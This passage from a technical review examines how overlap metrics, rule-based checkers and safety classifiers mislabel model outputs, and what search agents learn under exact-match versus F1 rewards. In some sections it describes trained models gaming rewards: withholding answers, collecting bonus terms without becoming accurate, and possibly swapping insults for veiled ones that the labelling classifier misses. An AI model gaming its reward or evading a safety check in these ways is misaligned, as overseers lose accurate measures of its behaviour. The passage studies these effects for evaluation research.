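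A label that favours short answers is at least better than nothing for picking out correct answers from a fixed model's output. It is less reliable in training, because training changes the model. A model can learn to write shorter answers without learning any new facts, and once all its answers are short, their length no longer separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

Repetition separates length from content completely. If a response consists of the reference answer written out $c$ times, its F1 and ROUGE-L are both $2/(c+1)$, by the same arithmetic as for a list of guesses. Two copies score 0.67, four score 0.40 and six score 0.29, so the sixth copy turns a good label into a bad one at a threshold of 0.3. (Under Wan and colleagues' set-based F1, repetition costs nothing.)

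Janiak and colleagues duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers to test how repetition affects the AUROC of hallucination detection. With four repetitions, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on one dataset, from 0.842 to 0.948 on another and from 0.843 to 0.919 on the third. Detection appeared to improve although the answers contained the same facts. Janiak and colleagues do not report how the ROUGE scores themselves changed, but repetition probably made the ROUGE labels depend even more on length, which many detectors also track. Eigenscore, for instance, had a correlation of 0.89 with length for Mistral.

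### What models learn from exact match and from F1

The arithmetic shows which behaviour an overlap metric rewards, but a model may not find every way to exploit the metric. The best evidence comes from search agents, because several groups have trained them with exact match and with F1. They used F1 as a graded reward, without a threshold.

Unlike exact match, F1 can give an uncertain model a higher reward for naming two answers than for naming one. Suppose 1887 and 1889 each have probability 0.5. Naming one year scores 0.5 on average under either reward. Writing "1887 1889" always scores 0.67 under F1 and 0 under exact match. More generally, if the best one-word guess has probability $p$ and the second-best has probability $q$, naming both scores $\tfrac{2}{3}(p+q)$ on average under F1, which is more than $p$ whenever $q > p/2$. Training with F1 as the reward should therefore produce somewhat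 longer answers.

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia and answer questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They used PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. Over the first 250 steps of training the 7B model, answers were longer when the reward was F1 than when it was exact match, averaging 2.85 and 2.42 respectively, apparently in tokens. The cause may be hedging, or it may be that an inessential word loses only part of the reward under F1 but all of it under exact match.

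F1 also gave worse results. The table shows the average exact match over seven sets of test questions, and results from a second group that found the opposite. For the results in the last column, the builders added a small incentive to answer.

| Experiment | Exact-match reward | F1 reward | F1 with an incentive to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 7B model | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.429 |
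| Xu and colleagues, 3B model | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.321 |
| Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8B model | 0.271 | 0.305 | 0.307 |

Training on F1 led to lower F1 test scores than training on exact match, though one would expect the opposite. The 7B model scored 0.471 in F1 after training on F1 and 0.496 after training on exact match. For the 3B model the difference was negligible, with scores of 0.350 and 0.352. Xu and colleagues give a single figure for each reward with no spread across repeated runs, so the 3B result could easily be noise.

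### Models that stop answering

The F1 runs did badly mainly because the models stopped giving answers. Xu and colleagues measured the share of questions the model answered separately from its accuracy on those questions. When the overall score dropped sharply, the share of answered questions fell too, while accuracy on the answered questions stayed fairly stable. They call this answer avoidance and saw it in both model sizes.

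They attribute it to a tie in the reward, since a missing answer and a wrong answer both score zero. To break the tie they subtracted small penalties:

$$R = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. With this reward the collapse disappeared, and both models did better than with exact match. For the 7B model the lead was only 0.007, and exact match was still ahead on two of the seven test sets. Xu and colleagues conclude that F1 with penalties beats exact match, but they compare it with exact match without penalties. The same penalties might have improved the exact-match runs too.

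The tie cannot be the whole explanation, because it also exists under exact match, where it is more of a problem. F1 is never lower than exact match, and both are zero when the model gives no answer, so attempting an answer scores at least as high on average under F1 as under exact match. If models withheld answers only because answering scored too low, the exact-match runs should have collapsed first. The penalties may well have stopped the collapse, but that does not show what caused it.

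### A small model with the opposite ranking

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They used GRPO with five attempts per question, on questions from MuSiQue that each require two to four linked facts. They tested three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference. They trained with each reward three times, using different random seeds.

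Before training, the model's average exact match on seven test sets was 0.092. After up to 180 steps, it was 0.271 when the reward was exact match, 0.305 when it was F1, and 0.307 when it was F1 with the floor. The exact-match reward came last at all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, the probability of this would be $(1/3)^3$, or about 0.037. Jayadas and colleagues point out that they had not registered this prediction in advance, and that the probability of the same reward coming last all three times, whichever reward it was, is 0.111.

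Their proposed cause is that a group of attempts with identical scores has a zero gradient in GRPO. At the start of training, only about 4.7% of attempts matched the reference exactly. If every attempt had that chance of success, all five attempts would fail in $0.953^5$, or 79%, of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those questions. The true share would be higher because some questions are much harder than others. F1 can still give failed attempts different scores based on their word overlap with the reference, so fewer groups have a zero gradient.

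Jayadas and colleagues did not record the spread of scores within groups, so they could not test this directly, but they found that the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients at every seed, as the explanation predicts. They also note that larger groups might help as much as a different reward. With 16 attempts per question, the share of groups in which every attempt fails would drop from 79% to 46% by the same calculation.

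Most of the exact-match models' deficit seems to have come from failing to finish. Across the test sets that require several facts, 22.8% of their attempts aborted, meaning they used up their turns or ended without a readable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among completed attempts with two searches, the exact-match models were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the floor. This comparison may favour the exact-match models, because a model that aborts more often may be dropping the harder questions.

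That fits the difference between the rewards. During training, an attempt that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens scored zero. Under exact match, a finished attempt with a wrong answer also scored zero, so finishing added little expected reward unless the answer was likely to be right. Under F1, a wrong answer scored above zero if it shared a word with the reference. By the end of training, about 1% of attempts in the F1 runs reached the limit, compared with 10% to 36% in the exact-match runs.

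The floor strengthens the incentive to finish but does not necessarily produce more correct answers. At one seed, F1 with the floor had the highest peak training reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training (20.5%), because it rewards wrong answers in the right format. Choosing between these runs by training reward alone would therefore have been a mistake.

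Jayadas and colleagues caution that their result covers one model and one training set, and that they stopped several runs for budget reasons while the model was still improving. They also chose each run's best checkpoint on the same questions they used to report its score, which inflates all the scores, perhaps unequally. F1 led exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points at the three seeds, and they consider only the last of these clearly larger than the selection effect. But that lead was also the least durable. When they continued those runs to step 310, exact match recovered from 0.249 to 0.318 while F1 rose from 0.318 to 0.352, which halved the lead.

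### A steady reward with falling accuracy

A third report, Verma (2026), *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run that gives evidence about adding terms to a reward but little evidence about F1. In one chapter, a search agent's "F1 reward" holds at 0.50 while its exact match falls from 26.8% to 19.9%. Later chapters show that the reward also included a bonus for answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages, and penalties for many, repeated or malformed searches. Each of these terms counted whether or not the answer was correct, so the agent could collect the bonus and avoid the penalties without being right.

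Verma also trained an agent on F1 alone. It made more and more unnecessary searches, its training collapsed, and Verma stopped the run near step 600. This failure is different from answer avoidance. The book also doesn't cleanly compare F1 with exact match. An earlier agent got past a plateau when Verma replaced its binary reward with F1, but Verma changed two parts of the training algorithm at the same time.

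Verma's experience raises a question about Xu and colleagues' repair, which also adds reward terms that apply whether or not the answer is right. The difference may be that Xu and colleagues' terms are small and easy to satisfy. A model that searches once and gives any answer avoids both penalties, and can then increase its reward only by raising F1. Verma's bonus and penalties varied with how the agent searched and worded its answer, so the agent could gain more reward without becoming more accurate.

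The direction of a penalty matters too. Xu and colleagues had penalised the model for *not* searching, whereas Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, tried a fixed penalty for searching. The model cut back even on searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. They got better results by training on F1 alone first, then adding a penalty that applied only to fully correct answers.

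### Why the results conflict

In both controlled comparisons, one reward did worse largely because the model trained on it failed to give answers. That reward was F1 for Xu and colleagues and exact match for Jayadas and colleagues. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when models stop answering, and only secondarily about which metric leads to more accurate answers.

Model size may explain the difference. Exact match led by 3.1 points at 7B and by 0.9 at 3B, but trailed by 3.4 at 0.8B. This pattern would fit if small models produce too few exact matches to learn from. But the 0.8B experiment also used a different algorithm and harder questions, so size may not be the cause. Jayadas and colleagues also cite a counterexample, the search agent R1-Searcher, whose builders found F1 better than exact match at 7B, though they ran that comparison with only one seed.

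The choice of algorithm probably explains part of the conflict. Xu and colleagues used PPO, which, unlike GRPO, can still learn from five failures in a row because it does not compare attempts only with one another. Exact match should therefore be less of a handicap under PPO. This explains why exact match did not lose in their experiments, but not why F1 collapsed.

Training with F1 also does not always collapse on the questions they used. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes on the same two datasets, with GRPO and F1. They report rising scores for the 3B model and no collapse in the first stage of training, when F1 was the only reward. Jayadas and colleagues' runs with plain F1 did not collapse either, although they too had no penalty for a missing answer. Evidently, the lack of such a penalty is not enough to make a model avoid answering.

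Some of these runs may have been too short to show a collapse. Xu and colleagues describe the first 250 steps of their F1 run as stable, so the collapse came later. Jayadas and colleagues compared their rewards at 180 steps and ended their longest runs at about 310. Tang and colleagues ended the F1-only stage once validation scores stopped improving. Models may learn faster from F1 at first, while exact match may be safer over a long run. That would also fit the late recovery of exact match at 0.8B. But steps in different experiments are not equivalent, since the models, algorithms and amounts of data per step differ, and F1 was still ahead at the end of the longest 0.8B runs.

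This leaves the collapse under F1 in Xu and colleagues' experiments unexplained. F1 rewarded answering at least as much as exact match did, yet the models stopped answering. Finding the cause would require training the same model with each reward, with and without a penalty for missing answers, over several seeds and well past 250 steps. The most informative missing run is exact match with Xu and colleagues' two penalties, which would show whether F1 contributes anything to the best result in their table.

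## How often overlap labels reject acceptable responses

The search-agent experiments show what a model learns from overlap scores, but not how many of the labels are wrong. Finding that out requires having the same responses judged again, by either people or a language model whose verdicts people have checked.

### Two ways to count false rejections

The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable responses that the label rejects. Some audits instead report the share of rejected responses that are acceptable. The two figures are easy to confuse and can differ greatly.

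Suppose a label rejects 10% of acceptable responses and 90% of unacceptable ones. A builder applies it to 1,000 responses from a weak model and 1,000 from a strong one.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable responses | 100 | 900 |
| Acceptable responses rejected | 10 | 90 |
| Unacceptable responses rejected | 810 | 90 |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of rejections that are false | 1.2% | 50% |

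The label works equally well in both columns, but half of its rejections are mistakes when the model is strong. If a share $a$ of the responses is acceptable, the false rejection rate is $f$, and the label accepts a share $g$ of the unacceptable responses, then

$$\text{share of rejections that are false} = \frac{a f}{a f + (1-a)(1-g)}.$$

This share grows as $a$ grows, so it rises during training as the model improves, even if the label's error rates stay the same.

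Someone who uses the labels to filter training data mainly needs to know the false rejection rate, which is the share of acceptable responses that the filter discards. The CRINGE loss, KTO and GRPO train on rejected responses as negative examples, so anyone using them also needs to know what share of the rejected responses were acceptable.

### Nine hundred answers with human labels

Valjakka and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. They drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources when the reference answer did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and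 the two agreed on 271. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81.

To test ROUGE-L fairly, they chose the threshold that best matched the human labels on two thirds of each model's answers and used it to label the remaining third. They repeated this until every answer had a label. The typical thresholds were 0.07 for Llama and Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral. The rates below are calculated from their error counts and the share of each model's answers that the annotator marked as hallucinated.

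| Model | Acceptable answers rejected | Unacceptable answers accepted | Rejections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25 of 166 (15%) | 68 of 134 (51%) | 25 of 91 (27%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 186 (14%) | 46 of 114 (40%) | 26 of 94 (28%) |
| Mistral-7B | 12 of 147 (8%) | 81 of 153 (53%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |
| All | 63 of 499 (13%) | 195 of 401 (49%) | 63 of 269 (23%) |

With a false rejection rate of 13%, about half of the unacceptable answers pass, because thresholds this low require very little overlap with the reference. If a 50-word answer and a 10-word reference share only the word "the", the ROUGE-L score is 2/(50 + 10), or 0.033, which is enough to pass at Mistral's threshold. Three shared words in the same order give 0.10, which is enough at the other two thresholds.

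The ROUGE-L labels still carry some information. Labelling every Llama answer good would produce 134 errors, while ROUGE-L produced 93. For each of the three models, ROUGE-L produced about a third fewer errors than labelling every answer good or every answer bad, whichever was better. But its labels differed from the first annotator's on 29% of answers, about three times as often as the second annotator's did on the subset that both annotators labelled.

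BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, made different errors but no fewer of them.

| Model | Acceptable answers rejected | Unacceptable answers accepted | Rejections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50 of 166 (30%) | 51 of 134 (38%) | 50 of 133 (38%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 of 186 (30%) | 21 of 114 (18%) | 56 of 149 (38%) |
| Mistral-7B | 40 of 147 (27%) | 51 of 153 (33%) | 40 of 142 (28%) |
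| All | 146 of 499 (29%) | 123 of 401 (31%) | 146 of 424 (34%) |

ROUGE-L mislabelled 258 answers in total, BERTScore 269 and METEOR 283. METEOR, an overlap metric that also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word, rejected 21% of the acceptable answers and accepted 44% of the unacceptable ones. If false rejections are the main concern, ROUGE-L with a very low threshold is the best of the three, although it also accepts the most unacceptable answers.

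All these thresholds were chosen using human labels. A builder who had such labels for every new model and set of questions would have less need for overlap labels, and most researchers simply use a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5. Valjakka and colleagues do not report errors at those values, but any answer that fails at 0.07 also fails at 0.3 and 0.5, so false rejections must be at least as common there.

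The length of the answers suggests that rejections of acceptable answers are much more common. Among 140 answers that both annotators accepted, the median length was 51 words. An answer of that length can reach an overlap score of 0.3 only if the reference has at least nine words, and 0.5 only if it has at least 17. Many references are far shorter, such as "Melbourne" for a question about which city the River Yarra flows through.

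The rates also depend on what the annotators counted as acceptable. They accepted "I am not sure" because it contains no false claim. ROUGE-L will usually reject that response, so some of the 63 false rejections may be labels that suit a builder who wants a model to answer questions. The annotators also rejected right answers with a false detail attached, such as "Paris, founded in 1887", so some of the 195 false acceptances may have answered the question correctly.

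Of the 900 answers, 258 were cut off at the model's limit of 96 or 128 tokens. The kappa between ROUGE-L and the annotator was 0.25 on these answers and 0.45 on complete ones. A builder who lets models finish might see fewer errors than the tables show, though the human annotators also agreed slightly less on the unfinished answers (0.75, versus 0.83 on complete ones).

### The usual threshold of 0.3

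*The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE-L, at a conventional threshold, with human judgments. Janiak and colleagues had three people judge each of 200 answers that Mistral gave to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. According to the results table, ROUGE-L rejected 96% of the wrong answers (a recall of 0.96), but 40% of the answers it rejected were wrong (a precision of 0.40). Its agreement with the human verdicts was 0.14. One passage of the paper describes ROUGE's precision as high, but the table and the abstract both contradict it.

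These figures fit only one set of counts for 200 answers. People judged 130 answers correct, and ROUGE-L rejected 100 of them, or 77%. It accepted only 3 of the 70 wrong answers. Cohen's kappa for these counts is 0.14, which matches the reported agreement. On the same answers, GPT-4o-mini rejected 24 of the 130 correct ones and accepted 3 of the wrong ones.

Janiak and colleagues chose cases in which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, to study how ROUGE fails, so the 77% is not an estimate of how often ROUGE-L rejects correct answers in general. The sample must also include some agreements, since ROUGE-L rejected 167 answers and GPT-4o-mini rejected 91, so they agreed in rejecting at least 58. But disagreements are clearly over-represented, which makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on a random sample.

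Results from the complete datasets avoid this problem, although the verdicts come from GPT-4o-mini instead of people. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L at 0.3 accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers when the prompt contained no examples, while GPT-4o-mini considered 39.0% correct. Even if every answer that ROUGE-L accepted was correct, it must have rejected at least 31.2 of those 39.0 points, or 80% of the correct answers. The same subtraction gives a minimum false rejection rate for each dataset, model and prompt:

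| Model and prompt | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no example answers | 80% | 77% | 55% |
| Mistral, five example answers | 42% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama, no example answers | 44% | 19% | 17% |
| Llama, five example answers | 4% | 0% | 8% |

The true rates are higher wherever ROUGE-L also accepted wrong answers. For Llama on SQuAD with five examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L accepted 22.0% of the answers and GPT-4o-mini only 18.3%, so at least a sixth of the answers ROUGE-L accepted were wrong by GPT-4o-mini's standard.

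GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes, but in the human study it rejected correct answers more often than it accepted wrong ones. If it is similarly strict on the complete datasets, they contain more correct answers than it counted, and ROUGE-L rejected an even larger share of them. Refusals counted as wrong in this study, the opposite of Valjakka and colleagues' rule for "I am not sure". This choice makes a large difference for some models, such as Llama, which refused to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when given five examples in the prompt.

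The minimum rejection rates for ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 also apply to exact match, because any answer that passes exact match scores well above 0.3 on ROUGE-L. When Mistral answers NQ-Open questions without examples in the prompt, exact match would reject at least 80% of its correct answers.

Janiak and colleagues also compared several metrics with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, averaging over the three datasets. For Mistral prompted without examples, 37% of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected were correct by those verdicts, compared with 41% for BERTScore and 43% for BLEU. The share among all the answers was also 43%. BLEU rejected nearly every answer, and those it rejected were about as likely to be correct as answers picked at random, so they would have been useless here as negative examples.

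### Rule-based checkers in mathematics and science

Labels for mathematics have the advantage that they do not depend on the length of the working. The model writes its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares only the contents of the box with the reference. Better programs also apply some algebra, so they treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Such a rule-based checker is essentially a more lenient version of exact match.

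Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three popular checkers accept correct answers. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to decide which answers were equivalent to the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's judgements, including some from a science dataset, and the average kappa was 0.93. The table below gives the false rejection rates on responses from the strongest of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The science column comes from a separate test on WebInstruct-Verified, which includes subjects such as physics and finance.

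| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The Verl checker mostly compares strings. The other two interpret mathematical notation, which roughly halves the false rejections in mathematics. Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that checkers reject 14% of correct responses on average. That figure matches the average for Verl, while the other two average 7% and 8%.

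At least 98% of the answers that each checker accepted were correct, even in science. ROUGE-L with a tuned threshold, by contrast, accepts about half of all wrong answers. The answers a checker labels good are therefore safe to imitate, but its bad labels may be wrong.

The Hugging Face checker also did worse on responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the checker often fails to recognise. If so, a larger share of rejections are false when the model is stronger, because it gives fewer wrong answers and the checker rejects more of its right ones.

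In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a larger audit that covered only rejected responses. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to generate four responses to each of the more than 250,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified. They kept the 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required box but failed a checker called Prime Verifier. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged each response. Both considered 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The authors read 200 of these and disagreed with the models about only one.

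More than 38% of the checker's rejections were false. The abstract mistakenly describes this as a share of all the model's responses. The false rejection rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected, is much lower. The model gave four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or about a million in total, and the checker rejected 226,000. If it accepted the other 774,000 or so, and all of those were correct, it rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 correct responses, or about 10%. The rate would be higher if many responses had no boxed answer, because the checker would then have accepted fewer.

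A rate near 10% is similar to the other checkers' results. It produces so many false rejections because the model solves most of the problems, which leaves only about 139,000 justified rejections. The true number of false rejections may be higher than 87,000, because a response counted only if both models accepted it, and the manual check covered only those responses.

### Comparing the rates

| Task and responses | Label | False rejection rate | Rejections that are false | Who judged |
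|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions, three small models | ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 13% | 23% | a person |
| Mixed questions, three small models | BERTScore, tuned threshold | 29% | 34% | a person |
| Short-answer questions, Mistral without examples | ROUGE-L at 0.3 | at least 55–80% | 37% | GPT-4o-mini |
| Short-answer questions, Llama with five examples | ROUGE-L at 0.3 | at least 0–8% | 13% | GPT-4o-mini |
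| Four mathematics datasets | three rule-based checkers | 5–22% | not reported | GPT-4o |
| Big-Math-RL-Verified | Prime Verifier | about 10% or more | 38.5% | two models |
| General science | three rule-based checkers | 42–65% | not reported | GPT-4o |

ROUGE-L's false rejection rate depends on the setting. With the same threshold, it rejected at least 80% of correct answers in one setting and may have rejected very few in another. The difference was mainly whether the model wrote its answers in the same form as the references. Similarly, the checkers do well when most answers are numbers or formulas and badly when the answers are more varied. A builder therefore needs to measure the error rate on responses from the model in question, because a rate from somebody else's data is a poor guide.

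### Why acceptable responses fail

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much elaboration contributes to false rejections. They had a language model cut the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted down to the words that answer the question. People checked the shortened answers and discarded two faulty ones, leaving 138. The median length fell from 51 words to 12. A judge model told to reject any answer containing a claim missing from the reference rejected 73 of the 138 original answers but only 32 of the shortened ones, so elaboration accounts for more than half of these false rejections.

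That judge does not count words, but shortening answers should help at least as much with an overlap metric. A 12-word answer can reach a ROUGE-L score of 0.3 with a reference of only three words, while the longer answer needs a reference of nine.

Paraphrase lowers the score even when the answer is the right length. One TruthfulQA question asks what colour Greek and Roman statues originally were, and one of its references is "Greek and Roman statues were painted in vibrant hues". A model's correct answer opens with a 17-word sentence about "bright, vivid colors", a phrase that has no words in common with "vibrant hues". The sentence has a ROUGE-L score of 0.54, and five of the seven words it shares with the reference also appear in the question. "Greek and Roman statues were white", the misconception the question tests for, scores higher, at 0.67.

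In mathematics the wording of an answer matters less and the notation matters more. Huang and colleagues give the example of a problem about the diagonals of a polygon with $n$ sides. The reference is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four of the $n$ corners, and the model answered

$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24},$$

which is the same number. In another example the reference is $\pi/4$ and the model answered 45°. A checker can only accept this if it knows that the question is about an angle, and most rules compare the two answers without looking at the question.

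Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the false rejections in their mathematics audit into seven broad classes with 31 subdivisions. In the largest class, either the response or the reference contained ordinary words. The next largest was formatting differences, such as a missing space, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. Adding rules one at a time is slow because there are so many kinds of mismatch.

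In other cases, the reference is incomplete or wrong. Janiak and colleagues describe a question that asks for one element shown on a topographic map. The reference is "relief", the model answered "elevation", and the overlap is zero. They classify this as a failure to recognise equivalent terms, but the question has many correct answers, including rivers and roads, which even a metric that accepted every synonym of "relief" would reject. The audit of Big-Math-RL-Verified found three questions with incorrect reference answers, so a correct response to any of them would be rejected.

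Translation is the extreme case, because no list of references could include every good version of a paragraph. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had three commercial language models translate passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Specialists scored the translations without a reference, starting from 100 points and subtracting, for every 100 words, 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 25 for each critical one. A score of 95 counts in the study as good enough to convey the key claims and concepts, and the translations of an expository work averaged 95.2.

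The automatic metrics used two scholarly translations of that work as references. Both had passed peer review at major university presses, yet they differ significantly. Zainaldin and colleagues tested seven metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and found that none could distinguish better from worse among the high-quality translations. A threshold on any of these scores would therefore split good translations almost arbitrarily, and most of the translations it labeled bad would be good.

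## Labels from classifiers and from model confidence

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of counting shared words, so it can accept two good responses that have no words in common. Many classifiers need no reference answer, which makes them useful for judging qualities such as safety. Their errors depend on which examples they learned from and how closely new responses resemble those examples.

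### From a probability to a label

Suppose a safety classifier gives a reply a probability of 0.83 of being acceptable. With a threshold of 0.5, the reply gets a good label. What the 0.83 means depends on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 are acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{score} = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

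With a calibrated classifier, a threshold of 0.5 has the justification that it lacks for token F1. Every text above it is more likely to be acceptable than not, so no other threshold on the same score makes fewer errors on average. If a false acceptance costs $c_A$ and a false rejection costs $c_R$, the cheapest rule is to accept a text when

$$s \ge \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_R}.$$

If accepting an unsafe reply is four times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the threshold should be 0.8.

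Calibration does not guarantee that a classifier is useful. One that gives every text a score of 0.9 is calibrated if 90% of the texts are acceptable, but it cannot tell any of them apart. Calibration also holds only for a particular collection of texts, and it can fail when the share of unacceptable texts changes. If that share was $q_0$ in the collection used for calibration and is $q$ now, a text with a score of $u$ for being unsafe has true odds of

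$$\frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{q/(1-q)}{q_0/(1-q_0)},$$

provided that the safe texts and the unsafe texts are otherwise like those in the original collection.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) give a realistic value for $q$ in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the messages that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 sent in public conversations to be inappropriate. If a classifier was calibrated on texts of which half were unsafe, a chatbot message with an unsafe score of 0.5 has only a 1.1% chance of being unsafe. A message would have to score 0.989 to be as likely unsafe as safe, so a builder who kept the threshold at 0.5 would reject many harmless messages.

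### Text unlike the training data

The formula cannot correct the scores if the texts themselves are different. BlenderBot 3's original safety classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and on conversations with crowdworkers, some of whom were trying to provoke a chatbot. Xu and colleagues tested it on messages from the public website. They measured F1 for the unsafe class, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged messages that are unsafe and the share of unsafe messages that are flagged. The original classifier scored 51.4 out of 100, and a new version also trained on annotated website conversations scored 98.4.

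The comparison makes the old classifier look worse than it was. That classifier had been screening the chatbot's replies on the website, so the unsafe replies that got through were ones it had already missed. The new version scored about the same as the old one on three of the four older test sets. On the fourth, which consists of deliberately provocative messages, it scored 78.7, compared with 86.2 for the old version.

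When Xu and colleagues later used classifiers to label training data, they labeled a message good or bad only if the predicted probability was above 80%. Dropping the uncertain cases loses some data but reduces the number of wrong labels. The threshold doesn't help when a classifier is confidently wrong, which can easily happen with unfamiliar text.

### A classifier inside the training loop

In their work on the CRINGE loss, Adolphs and colleagues used classifiers to label replies that the model had written itself. The procedure is a loop:

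1. Train the model on human-labelled good and bad examples until it stops improving.
2. Have the model write new replies to the prompts in the original training data.
3. Have a classifier label each reply good or bad.
4. Add these replies to the training data and train again.

The new replies contain the model's remaining mistakes, which the original examples may not cover. Adolphs and colleagues trained for two rounds and used the classifier's labels only in the second. In a test on contradictions, a classifier judged 79.3% of the original model's replies consistent with the conversation, 95.3% after the first round, and 96.5% after the second.

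The evaluation is partly circular, because the classifier that labelled the safety data also measured the final model's safety. Let $s$ be the true share of safe replies, $f$ the share of safe replies that the classifier rejects, and $g$ the share of unsafe replies that it accepts. The measured share of safe replies is then

$$s(1-f) + (1-s)\,g.$$

Training on the classifier's labels can raise measured safety, the share of replies the classifier labels safe, by making replies safer or by replacing obvious insults with veiled ones that the classifier misses. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are unsafe and the classifier flags 30 of them, so measured safety is 70%. If training replaces 15 of those 30 with safe replies and the other 15 with veiled insults that the classifier misses, measured safety rises to 100%, while true safety rises from 60% to only 75%.

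Adolphs and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the Perspective API, a separate service that scores text for toxicity. These are the shares of replies to toxic prompts that each tool judged safe:

| Model | Classifier that labelled the training data | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 77.2% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% |
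| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% |

The second tool, the Perspective API, also rates the replies as less toxic after training. CRINGE's advantage over DIRECTOR, a rival method, is less certain. CRINGE leads by 4.7 points on the classifier that labelled its data, but the two are practically level on the Perspective API. On the validation prompts, CRINGE does lead on the Perspective API, by 1.9 points. One tool also passes 17.8 points more of the original model's replies than the other, although both could still miss the same kinds of veiled insult.

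A model could also pass a safety test by giving the same bland reply to everything. To check for this, Adolphs and colleagues measured token F1 against human replies in ordinary conversations. The score rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.6, so the model had evidently kept its ability to hold a normal conversation. But this is weak evidence of how it replies to toxic prompts, and the paper's three sample CRINGE replies to such prompts all begin with "I'm sorry".

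### A larger test with human raters

Xu and colleagues used the same loop to train BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3. They first trained a classifier on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, crowdworkers' annotations and existing safety data. It correctly classified 87.5% of test messages as good or bad. Its accuracy on messages in general is probably lower, because the test included only messages on which three annotators agreed.

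The classifier then labelled the chatbot's messages from the website, most of which no user had rated. In trials with a 3-billion-parameter model, the classifier's labels worked better than the users' ratings. Token F1 against expert replies was 16.5 for the original model, 15.2 after training on the users' ratings and 17.5 after training on the classifier's labels. A plausible reason is that the classifier can label every message and smooth out careless or malicious ratings.

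Crowdworkers judged the full 175-billion-parameter model, which avoids the circularity. They rated 85.3% of the old model's responses good, compared with 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after one, two and three rounds of training. This is good evidence that classifier labels can improve a chatbot when the classifier has learned from the same kind of conversation. But the test used only conversations that seemed safe, and the builders added rules for spotting repetition and missing punctuation after the first round, so not all of the gain can be credited to the classifier.

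Conversations with hostile users were harder. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model. Each of the last three rows adds something to the good-or-bad labels in the second row.

| Training data | Replies classified as good | Replies classified as safe, most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Good-or-bad labels | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Plus unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 64.8% |
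| Plus one stock safe reply as a good example | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Plus varied safe replies, good after unsafe messages and bad after safe ones | 90.4% | 99.6% |

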